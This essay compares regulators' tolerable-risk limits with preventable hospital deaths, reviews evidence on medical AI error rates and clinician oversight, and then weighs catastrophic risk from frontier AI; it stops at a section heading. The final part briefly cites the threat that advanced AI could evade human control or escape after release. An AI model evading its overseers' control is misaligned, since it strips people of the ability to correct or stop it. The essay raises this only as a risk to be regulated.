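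Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, divides risks into three bands. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the highest tolerable risk of death at about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Companies must reduce risks above those limits "almost irrespective of cost", according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. They must keep reducing risks in the middle band until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the gain in safety. Risks below about 1 in a million a year are broadly acceptable. In 2025 HSE said it had no intention of changing these principles.

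HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when society is willing to live with it for the sake of its benefits, and is confident that it is worth taking and properly controlled. The upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999–2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE expects companies to follow good practice whatever the estimated risk.

### The hospital toll in comparable units

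Rodwin and colleagues' estimate of 22,165 deaths, spread over about 34 million admissions a year, comes to roughly one preventable death per 1,500 admissions. The Institute of Medicine's upper estimate of 98,000 comes to about one in 340. The same deaths look quite different in other units:

| | 22,165 deaths a year | 98,000 deaths a year | Nearest limit elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per admission | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 340 | None |
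| Per American per year | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 10,000 (British public) |
| Per hour in hospital, if a stay lasts five days | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 10 million (accidents from aircraft systems, per flight hour) |

None of these comparisons is exact. Averaged over all Americans, the lower estimate is within HSE's limit for the public. But most people aren't admitted to hospital in a given year, and a single admission carries more than six times the risk that HSE would tolerate for a whole year.

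The aviation limit of one in a billion covers equipment. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of mistakes by crews and mechanics. Most preventable hospital deaths involve decisions by doctors and nurses, so a closer medical equivalent would be the chance that an infusion pump breaks down and kills the patient. The limits in other industries also mostly protect healthy people, whereas many of the patients in the hospital estimates did not have long to live.

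Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005) compared actual safety records, rather than targets, in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*. They put catastrophic accidents in civil aviation, nuclear power and European railways below one per million exposures (one flight, for example), and fatal adverse events in surgery at nearly one per 10,000 exposures. The risk of death was near 1 in 100 for the most ambitious operations, such as repairing complex heart defects in children, and close to one in a million for anesthesia in fairly healthy patients.

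Amalberti and colleagues trusted the ranking more than the exact values, and the anesthesia figure is especially doubtful because of disputes over how safe anesthesia has become. But even if that figure is ten times too low, risk still varies about a thousandfold between kinds of care. An average for all admissions is therefore little help in judging whether any particular risk is reasonable.

### Why patients might reasonably run more risk

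People who live near a nuclear plant bear a risk to supply electricity that everyone uses. A surgical patient takes a risk for their own benefit, is already in danger from a disease, has usually agreed to the operation, and would often do worse without it. Suppose 1,000 people have a condition that will kill them all, and an operation would save 900 but kill the other 100 sooner. Refusing to operate would avoid the 100 surgical deaths, but all 1,000 patients would die of the condition.

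In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more risk people accept when they choose it. He compared the death rates of various activities with their estimated benefits, assuming that accident records reveal what the public is willing to accept. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes his conclusion that people accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. Starr also suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease.

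If he was right, and if hospital care counts as voluntary, the tolerable risk for a patient would be 1,000 times the nuclear limit, or about 2 in 1,000 a year. For someone admitted once a year, the lower estimate of preventable hospital deaths would be within that limit, but the higher one would exceed it.

But Starr's data can't support such a precise ratio. Otway and Cohen found that his line for involuntary risks rested on four points, and that he had placed one of them arbitrarily because he had no estimate of its benefit. When they fitted curves to his data, the curves for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed, so no single ratio separated them. The results also depended heavily on his assumptions. For example, he valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave about $100.

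Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control affect which risks people accept. That seems right, but it is hard to say how voluntary medical care is. Someone who has cosmetic surgery chooses it freely, someone with a burst appendix has little choice, and an unconscious patient has none.

A better reason why medicine can't simply copy aviation, according to Amalberti and colleagues, is that ultrasafe industries refuse to do dangerous things. Airline pilots may not fly outside set limits on weather, traffic and equipment, even if they have the skill to do so. Flights are therefore very safe but often late or canceled. Canceling an operation doesn't protect a patient in the same way, because the patient still has the disease.

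Amalberti and colleagues say an industry must make four further changes to become ultrasafe. Individual professionals have to give up much of their autonomy and become interchangeable, as airline pilots are to their passengers, whereas patients often choose their surgeon. Senior leaders have to balance safety measures across the whole organization, so that one department doesn't protect itself in ways that harm another. The industry also has to remove rules that add complexity without making anyone safer. Even aviation had not done this by 2005, when European regulators were adding more than 200 policies, rules and guidance documents a year and never discarding old ones.

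Safety measures can also harm patients. Stricter rules on blood donation cut the risk of catching HIV or hepatitis from a transfusion about tenfold but also reduced the number of donors, so blood might not be available in an emergency. In France, doctors used less blood after a scandal over HIV-contaminated supplies, and Amalberti and colleagues report that severe anemia, which had almost disappeared, came back.

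One suggestion is that medicine could split into two tiers. Blood transfusion, radiotherapy and routine anesthesia could become nearly as safe as aviation. Intensive care units and surgical wards cannot control who arrives or how sick they are, so they could aim for a risk below 1 in 10,000. Their patients would have to accept more errors in return for more aggressive treatment.

### What the justification leaves out

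Most of these arguments compare treatment with no treatment. For a preventable death, the more relevant comparison is with the same treatment done properly. Betsy Lehman, the reporter who died of a fourfold chemotherapy overdose, had agreed to a dangerous drug because it might control her cancer. She had not agreed to the three extra doses a day that she received by mistake.

Kiani (2026), in *We could cut 180,000 preventable hospital deaths a year*, describes a case where the usual justifications are weaker still. Anders Pederson, a healthy young man, gave a kidney to his sister. He visited her the next morning, and hours later he developed severe pain and vomiting. Staff changed his pain medicine and missed warning signs. His mother found him blue and not breathing, and he died nine days later. Kiani blames poor monitoring and management of his medicines. Pederson had no disease that needed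 treatment. He had presumably accepted the known risks of donating a kidney, but he had not agreed to poor monitoring.

Amalberti and colleagues also criticize medicine for leaving obvious causes of error in place, listing exhausted staff, routine overtime, overloaded schedules and chronic staff shortages. They say that few other dangerous fields have so many of these problems. Their argument about refusing patients explains why emergency surgery will never be as safe as flying, but it does not justify leaving surgeons short of sleep.

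### Why known harm persists

Preventable deaths attract little attention because they happen one at a time. On the lower estimate, about 60 Americans die this way each day, as many as would die if a full 180-seat airliner crashed every three days. Amalberti and colleagues note that people give less weight to scattered deaths, even when there are many, than to rare disasters that kill many people at once.

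HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. For an accident that kills exactly 50, that limit is equivalent to an average of 0.01 deaths a year. The average American hospital has three or four preventable deaths a year, based on the lower estimate and a total of about 6,100 hospitals. The many lives hospitals save justify accepting some risk, but they don't justify failing to investigate these deaths.

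Kiani adds that pilots, unlike doctors and nurses, usually die in the fatal accidents they cause. Travelers can refuse to fly with a dangerous airline, but patients often can't avoid a dangerous hospital. Kiani founded Masimo, which sells patient monitors, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. Still, his point about choice is hard to dispute, and it weakens the claim that patients accept the risk voluntarily.

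Hospitals can earn more when something goes wrong. Eappen and colleagues (2013) studied 34,256 surgical patients in an American hospital system. After the direct costs of care, the hospitals kept about $39,000 more from a privately insured patient who had a complication than from one who didn't. For Medicare patients, the difference was about $1,700. This doesn't mean that hospitals harm patients for money, and many complications are unavoidable. But a hospital that pays to prevent complications may lose income as a result, and Medicare's penalties cover too few kinds of harm to make much difference.

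Effective remedies can also take years to spread. The Institute of Medicine's report included the argument that the conditions behind errors, such as heavy workloads and badly designed equipment, can in theory be detected and corrected before anyone is hurt. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) studied intensive care units in Michigan that adopted five precautions against infections from catheters in large veins, including washing hands and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Within 18 months the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The study had no control group, so some of the fall may have had other causes. Official guidelines already recommended the precautions, but many units had evidently not been following them consistently.

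Five years after the Institute's report, the physician Robert Wachter reviewed what had changed. According to Relias Media's *Retrospective look at landmark report*, he gave high marks to stronger regulation and wider use of information technology, but saw virtually no progress in making clinicians or health systems more accountable. He blamed the organization and culture of medicine and a lack of funding and training.

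### Preventable at what cost?

Reviewers who call a death preventable don't say what it would cost to provide better care to every patient, or whether the attempt would cause other harm.

Shorter shifts can make doctors less tired, but they also mean that doctors hand over their patients more often, and each time they may forget to pass on something important. Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 117 American surgical training programs to either the standard limits on shifts or looser ones. Death or a serious complication followed 9.1 percent of operations under the looser limits and 9.0 percent under the standard ones. The trial suggests that fixing an obvious cause of error may save fewer lives than expected, but it doesn't show that fatigue is harmless, because both groups kept a cap of 80 hours a week.

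Kiani is much more optimistic. He claims that if every hospital adopted the practices his foundation recommends, preventable deaths would fall from about 200,000 a year to as few as 20,000. A reduction of 180,000 would be about eight times Rodwin and colleagues' estimate of all preventable hospital deaths. His main evidence is a children's hospital in California that adopted 20 of these practices and, he says, had no preventable deaths for more than six years. At a rate of one per 1,500 admissions, a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would have about 40 preventable deaths in that time. But that rate comes mainly from adults, who are much more likely than children to die in hospital, and the reported absence of preventable deaths depends on how carefully the hospital looked for them.

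Other industries may be too strict. *Risk within Reason*, an article by the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, argues that society overreacts to some risks, especially unlikely but dramatic ones, and virtually ignores others. If the nuclear limit is stricter than it needs to be, medicine's failure to meet a similar standard is not evidence of neglect.

HSE's middle band offers a more useful test than any fixed number. Under it, harm is neglected if a known measure could reduce it at a cost not grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Many catheter infections before 2006 would count as neglected, since the precautions against them were cheap and already recommended. Deaths from a very rare disease that doctors could catch only by scanning every patient with a headache probably would not, even if a reviewer who knew the outcome thought one of them was preventable.

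### Sorting the harm into three kinds

The inspector general's sample of Medicare patients from October 2018 allows a rough division. Reviewers judged 43 percent of harm events preventable, and hospitals had missed 49 percent of all the events they were asked about. If hospitals missed preventable harm as often as other harm, the events divide as follows:

| Kind of residual harm | Share of harm events | Example | Evidence of acceptance |
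|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted on purpose | At most 57% | Brain hemorrhages from alteplase | Strong, if someone weighed the risk against the benefit |
| Known but not prevented | 15–22% | Surgery delayed for five days without good reason | Weak |
| Preventable and not noticed | 21–28% | An overdose that staff mistake for the patient's disease | None |

The ranges reflect the 16 percent of events where the hospitals' answers were unclear. The top row is a maximum because reviewers may judge an injury unpreventable even if nobody considered the risk beforehand. Harm can also be unpreventable and unnoticed. Rofecoxib, for example, caused heart attacks that a doctor could not have foreseen from the label in 2000, and neither regulators nor patients had knowingly accepted them.

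The other two rows are also hard to tell apart, because staff who dismissed an injury as a known complication may have noticed it but not realized they could have prevented it.

The preventable share may be different for deaths than for injuries. The same reviewers judged seven of 11 deaths preventable, which would leave at most four that anyone could have accepted on purpose. Studies of drug-related deaths in hospital put the preventable share at just under half. The 11 deaths are too few to show which figure is closer for hospital deaths in general, but on either figure, a large share of the deaths were not a harm that anyone had agreed to accept.

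### Can a death toll show what society accepts?

Starr inferred what risks the public accepts from past deaths. Otway and Cohen objected that people act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information, while accident statistics measure only the actual risks. Their objection is especially strong for hospitals. Patients rarely know how many preventable deaths their hospital has, hospitals overlook about half of the harm they cause, and researchers' national estimates differ more than tenfold. Since nobody has managed to measure the level of risk, people can't have knowingly accepted it.

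Ignorance is a weaker excuse for governments and hospital managers, who have known since 1999 that preventable deaths number at least in the thousands and probably in the tens of thousands. They have also had proven ways to prevent some of these deaths. By not using those methods, they tolerated the harm in practice, even if none of them would defend it. This does not meet HSE's definition of tolerance, which requires confidence that the risk is properly controlled.

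The total number of deaths is therefore, at best, an upper limit on what society accepts. Decisions made by people who roughly knew the risk are much better evidence. When the FDA's advisers voted to bring back natalizumab, for example, they had estimates of both its benefit and its risk of brain infection. No one has held a similar vote on whether one preventable death per 1,500 hospital admissions is acceptable.

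## Should AI that can hurt one person at a time be allowed medicine's error rate?

An AI tool is worth using if it harms fewer patients than the care they would otherwise get, so medical AI should have to meet that standard rather than be perfect. It is hard to show that a tool does. AI systems do well on written medical cases, but the clinic trials of AI advice described below have not shown that patients end up healthier. A single fault in a widely used system can also injure the same kind of patient everywhere it is used.

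These systems are mostly diagnostic software, such as programs that read X-rays, and chatbots that give medical advice to doctors or patients. Their failures look like ordinary medical errors, such as a missed cancer or a needless prescription.

### Does it matter if nobody can explain the answer?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine puts too much trust in explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concluded that since a plausible explanation can mislead doctors this badly, they should judge a tool mainly by its accuracy in tests. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because a less accurate tool misses more diagnoses.

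One of his examples is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who needed intensive care. London therefore wanted regulators to limit each tool to the tasks on which it had passed tests. That seems right, but people have to notice a problem before they can guard against it, which is easier when they can inspect the model.

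Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, replied that accuracy doesn't guarantee better health. Doctors may ignore or misread the output of a system they don't understand, so a less accurate tool that they use well could do more good. The paper also cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that interpretable models can often match opaque ones, especially on structured data such as medical records. Her argument is less helpful for chatbots, which have no simple substitute.

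The two sides disagree less than they seem to. London also wanted developers to test AI against usual care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and to keep checking it afterward.

### Can AI be tested like a drug?

In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, the philosophers Ratti and Zuchowski think London's comparison of AI to drugs is better used as a source of ideas for how to test AI than as a prediction that randomized trials will work for it. Drugs and AI are both opaque, but in their view opacity doesn't make something suitable for trials. Experience has shown that trials work for drugs, and AI needs its own evidence.

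The main idea Ratti and Zuchowski take from drug development is that a trial shows whether a drug works and at what dose, in which kind of patient and for which outcome. Doctors have less reason to rely on the drug outside those limits. Ratti and Zuchowski want AI developers to provide similar information, including who should use the system, what data it learned from, how it trades missed cases against false alarms, and what decisions it is meant to support.

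They also describe how AI can fail after passing its tests. A network that reads scans may have learned to rely on a mark in the image unrelated to the disease, and will make mistakes at a hospital whose images lack the mark. A system that learned to recognize COVID-19 from its early symptoms may become less accurate as the virus mutates. Drugs can have a similar problem, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic.

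A bigger difference is that a drug's molecule stays the same after approval, while a developer can replace an AI model overnight. The new version may well be better on average, but a trial of the old version doesn't show that the new one is safe.

Trials are still possible. Ratti and Zuchowski cite a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or by one radiologist with AI support. In the early results, the two groups had similar cancer detection rates, and the radiologists using AI had much less work.

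### The argument for parity

The argument for holding AI to the same standard as doctors depends only on what would happen to the same patients without AI. It doesn't require society to have accepted medicine's error rate, which for the most part it hasn't.

Newman-Toker and his colleagues estimated that American doctors initially miss 17.5 percent of strokes, or about 166,000 a year. Using an AI tool that missed 15 percent would reduce that number by about 24,000. A regulator who rejected the tool because it still missed strokes would leave patients with the higher error rate.

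The comparison has to include false alarms, since a tool that diagnosed a stroke in everyone would never miss one. It also has to consider what care each person would otherwise get. A chatbot with a fairly high error rate may be an improvement for someone who can't see a doctor for weeks, but dangerous for someone it persuades to stay away from the emergency department.

### Harmful advice on paper

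Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test of how often AI gives dangerous medical advice, and ran it on newer models in 2026. They started with 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated many possible actions, partly on how much harm could come from taking a bad one or omitting a good one. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed that it was.

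Across 20 recent language models and four specialized clinical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent. The specialized tools, which look up medical references before answering, had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. The systems are probably somewhat better than this suggests, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. But all the models did worse when the researchers changed details of a case that should not have affected the advice.

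Wu and colleagues also had 101 American physicians work through six cases each, with and without AI. They scored higher when they could use a chatbot, but still lower than many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out some of the chatbot's good suggestions. This is the best evidence here for parity, but it comes from written plans, where a busy doctor may leave out advice that seems obvious. The study also didn't follow any patients to see if they did better.

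Chatbots also give unsafe answers to questions from patients. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), Draelos and colleagues put 222 such questions to four chatbots and found that 5 to 13 percent of the answers were unsafe. Those models are now several generations old.

### What happened in real clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI tool reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must look at a red alert before continuing, but they can overrule it.

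*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool, 39,849 visits in all. Independent physicians read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days later, 3.8 percent of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study and helped analyze it.

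The published figures imply that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it. Nearly all the patients who answered the follow-up call said they felt better, so most of these errors can't have done much visible harm. The reviewers' agreement on what counted as a treatment error was poor (kappa 0.22), similar to the New York reviewers' agreement on negligence.

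*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial at Penda that then measured outcomes more carefully, enrolling 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. The two groups of clinicians worked in different mixes of clinics, and after adjusting for this the researchers found the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all.

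The trial was too small to reveal much about rare harm. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital stays during the study to the tool. But by the rule of three, finding no such cases among 4,693 patients would still be consistent with a serious harm rate as high as about 1 in 1,560. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be roughly 250 patients. Agweyu and colleagues note that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. They also caution that their results apply to one version of GPT-4o, which is now old.

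*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) suggests why better notes might not mean healthier patients. In the study, health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician examined the same patient independently and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who saw only the written notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

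The effect on laboratory testing was also mixed. The AI feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add needless tests for anemia and urinary infections. This weakens the findings of Korom and colleagues, whose reviewers also saw only the notes, and is a reason for caution about every test of AI based on written cases.

There is strong evidence that AI matches doctors on written cases, but still little evidence that it does so with real patients. Newer models may do better in clinics, but new trials are needed to test this.

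### The same 1 percent, spread out or shared

Two systems with the same error rate can pose very different risks. Suppose a million patients need a diagnosis. In one case, 1,000 doctors see 1,000 patients each, and each doctor independently misdiagnoses 1 percent of them. In the other, a single AI system diagnoses everyone. It misdiagnoses the 1 percent of patients who have a particular feature and is right about everyone else.

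| Per million patients | Independent doctors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Who is at risk | Everyone, at 1 in 100 | Only patients with the feature, who are certain to be misdiagnosed |
| Errors left after a second opinion from the same source | About 100 | 10,000 |
| Errors if someone finds and fixes the cause after 100,000 patients | No single cause to fix | 1,000 |

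A second doctor would catch 99 percent of the first doctor's mistakes, while a second copy of the AI would repeat all of the first copy's mistakes. The harm from AI errors also falls on one group. De Kok's *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm* describes an American algorithm that chose patients with complex illnesses for extra care. Because it relied on past health spending, it overlooked more than half of the Black patients who should have qualified. An acceptable average error rate could easily hide a fault like this.

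Testing may not reveal the fault. A random sample of 300 patients would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one with the feature, but a sample from a hospital that rarely sees such patients might include none. These faults can also cause errors that few humans would make. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?*, a 2022 study, found that the AI misread 14 of 148 X-rays that more than 90 percent of radiologists had read correctly. It reported a fracture in a child's shoulder that all 26 radiologists had correctly read as normal.

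One advantage of the shared fault is that a developer can correct it for everyone at once, whereas nobody can retrain 1,000 doctors overnight. But each of 1,000 clinics would see only about ten of the errors and might take them for bad luck, so somebody has to collect reports from all of them. Those reports may be incomplete, since hospitals miss about half of patient harm.

The example exaggerates the difference in two ways. Doctors' mistakes aren't really independent, because some cases are hard for everyone and doctors learn from the same textbooks. For example, many doctors made the same mistake in prescribing heart-rhythm drugs that may have caused up to 50,000 premature deaths. AI systems' errors also seem to overlap only partly, since Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies gave safer advice than a single company's models reviewing their own work.

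Still, the argument supports a stricter standard for a system that one company supplies to millions of people. Regulators should look at error rates for separate groups of patients as well as the average rate, and require a way to detect a shared fault quickly.

### Can a doctor catch the mistakes?

The usual answer to these worries is to have a clinician approve whatever the AI recommends. According to *Clinician in the loop*, a *BMJ* analysis by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this. The analysis gives the example of a specialist who examines a thyroid lump and thinks it is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the specialist accepts the AI's answer, the patient could get needless and possibly harmful treatment. The specialist would need time to justify overruling it, and if the AI was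 right, the cancer would be diagnosed late and the specialist could be liable.

Toro-Tobon argues that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and can't see how the system reached its answer. A *Lancet* viewpoint, summarized in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), similarly describes human review as more symbolic reassurance than real protection.

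The clinical studies support this criticism. In Nigeria, health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. At Penda, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 4.2 percent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They also considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72 percent of cases. Clinicians therefore seem to reject a lot of good advice without reliably filtering out the bad.

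Some people conclude that AI should make clinical decisions without a human. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel think keeping humans in the loop may make care worse. In a survey, 99 percent of physicians said doctors should keep the final say. Both sides have something to gain. The comparison by Wu and colleagues partly supports the AI advocates, but it covered written consultations, where nobody has to examine a patient or notice that something important is missing from the record.

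Human review could work better under the right conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a proposal for what reviewers need: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Few overloaded clinics can offer all of these. Where a clinic can't, a regulator should assume that many errors will reach the patient, and approve the tool only if it would still be safe enough.

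That would also make it easier to decide who is responsible. De Kok argues that harm from AI is harder to attribute than ordinary medical harm because it can arise from the data, the code and the way a hospital uses the system. The difference is smaller than he suggests, since Betsy Lehman's fatal overdose also had several causes. But when a fault lies in the model, usually only the developer can find and fix it, so it makes little sense to leave the liability with the doctor.

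### Is it a bias to expect more of machines?

People often accept fewer errors from AI than from doctors. At a Copenhagen hospital, a new AI tool for diagnosing knee arthritis misclassified its first patient, and the team that had introduced it wondered what error rate would be acceptable. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) surveyed the radiology staff for *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* On average, the staff would accept errors in 11.3 percent of cases from humans and 6.8 percent from AI.

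Applying that gap strictly could harm patients. If radiologists really made errors in 11.3 percent of cases and an AI made them in 9 percent, rejecting the AI would mean 23 more errors per 1,000 patients.

In *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants were much more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a cancer than of an AI that did, because people make mistakes. That may be a good reason not to blame the radiologist, but it makes no difference to the woman whose cancer was missed. Two participants gave a better reason to be stricter with AI: its mistakes could be systematic, while one radiologist might miss only a few cancers in a day.

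The preference may also be weaker than such answers suggest. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, people with an eye disease ranked different ways of reading their test results. They cared much more about the error rate and whether there was a second check than about whether a human or an AI read the results, although some had written that AI should not be used at all.

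Reasonable caution about small tests could explain part of the gap. If a hospital tries a tool on 200 patients, the observed error rate has to be about 6.8 percent or lower to rule out a true rate above 11.3 percent. A test on 10,000 patients would remove that reason for demanding such a wide margin. The risk of a shared fault would remain, but a lower average error rate protects poorly against it. Reporting results separately for different groups of patients and monitoring the tool closely after release would protect better.

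The case for expecting AI to keep improving after it has matched doctors is stronger. A software correction can reach every clinic that uses the tool, so the cost per patient is often small, and HSE's test of gross disproportion would then usually require the fix. Doctors' current error rate also includes neglected harm that nobody judged acceptable. Beating that rate can justify introducing an AI tool, but known faults that can be fixed should still be corrected.

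## Would medicine's tolerance be acceptable for AI that could harm everyone at once?

Medicine's tolerance for harm would not be acceptable for AI that could harm everyone at once. Accepting medicine's toll from AI that could kill everyone would mean accepting a yearly chance of extinction between about 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 2,700, far above the limits that regulators set for much smaller disasters. Much of medicine's toll is also harm that nobody agreed to. Comparing AI to dangerous surgery on a dying patient is a better argument for taking risks with it, but that argument assumes benefits that nobody has demonstrated and consent that nobody has asked for.

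The concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and about a possible superintelligence that would exceed human ability at every cognitive task. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe two ways such systems might cause a catastrophe. The systems could help terrorists acquire biological weapons, or they could evade human control and do large-scale harm on their own, a risk the researchers call more speculative.

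### Medicine's toll as a risk to everyone

Rodwin and colleagues' estimate of 22,165 preventable hospital deaths a year is about one death for every 15,000 Americans. The Institute of Medicine's upper estimate of 98,000 is about one for every 2,700. Suppose preventable hospital deaths stopped, but each year there was a 1 in 15,000 chance of an event that killed all 340 million Americans. The expected number of deaths (the number who would die multiplied by the probability) would still be about 22,700 a year, and each person's risk would be the same as before.

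An AI catastrophe might not be confined to one country, so the table applies the same rates to the world's 8.2 billion people. The first row is the limit many regulators use for one person's risk of death from a hazardous activity.

| Yearly chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths a year | Chance of extinction within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,200 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 15,000 | 550,000 | 0.7% |
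| 1 in 2,700 | 3 million | 3.6% |

Some published figures for AI risk are much higher than any of these. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competition between AI companies, uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project. In that scenario, developing advanced AI at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent. The paper also includes a milder case, in which the chance would fall from 25 to 10 percent.

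These numbers are assumptions in a worked example, not forecasts, and a catastrophe might leave survivors. But even at medicine's higher rate, the cumulative risk would take nearly three centuries to reach 10 percent.

Some people who build AI are worried too. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) recounts that in September Jacob Coxon, who had worked for the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, accused them of risking human extinction by racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Researchers at Anthropic backed the warning. Klainerman, a mathematician, thinks AI is nowhere near improving itself without human help, and that predicting it will soon kill everyone is irresponsible.

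Warnings like these are opinions, and the people who speak out may be more worried than their colleagues. But doubting the warnings does not show that the risk is as low as medicine's. To put the risk below 1 in 2,700 a year, a person has to be more than 99.96 percent sure that the next year will pass without a catastrophe.

### Why equal expected deaths are not equally acceptable

Two hypothetical countries each have 340 million people. In the first, preventable hospital errors kill about 22,700 patients every year. In the second, nobody dies from such errors, but each year there is a 1 in 15,000 chance that everyone dies. After ten years, the first country has lost about 227,000 people, while the second has a 99.93 percent chance of having lost no one. The average person's annual risk is the same in both, so someone who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to prefer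 either country.

There are still good reasons to think the second country's risk is worse. Doctors in the first country can learn from its deaths by investigating them, comparing hospitals and trying out remedies, as intensive care units did with catheter infections. In the second country, nobody would be left to learn from the first disaster. Smaller accidents might give some warning, but only if weaker AI systems fail in the same ways as the stronger ones that follow.

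Regulators and manufacturers can also stop a drug once people start dying. The makers of natalizumab suspended it after two cases of brain infection. A developer can withdraw or correct a faulty AI model too, but that would not help if the model had already escaped control, or if the developer had published its weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to copy.

Most patients agree to their treatment, though not to preventable errors, and hope to benefit from it. Almost nobody at risk from an AI catastrophe has agreed to that risk. British regulators set a limit ten times stricter for risks imposed on the public than for risks to workers. By that reasoning, a risk imposed on the whole world should also face a strict limit.

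Unlike scattered deaths in hospitals, extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. People disagree about how much that matters.

### What limits do regulators set for large accidents?

Many regulators use two kinds of limit, one for the risk to an individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once. According to Koessler and colleagues, the individual limit is often one in a million a year. For an event that would kill everyone, meeting that limit would mean keeping its yearly chance below one in a million. Medicine's rate is 67 to 370 times higher.

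Limits for large accidents vary much more. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

Some regulators become stricter as the number of possible deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × *N* people is 1 in 100,000 a year, divided by *N*²:

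| Deaths in one accident | Highest permitted probability a year | Expected deaths a year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

The Dutch regulator requires an accident that kills 100 times as many people to be 10,000 times less likely, so the expected deaths in the last column fall as accidents get larger. Extended to 8.2 billion deaths, the formula would permit a probability with 22 zeros after the decimal point. The regulator did not design the formula for extinction, and no one could show that an activity met such a limit. Still, the formula shows that at least one regulator does not treat equal expected deaths as equally acceptable.

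### Why AI companies rarely use such limits

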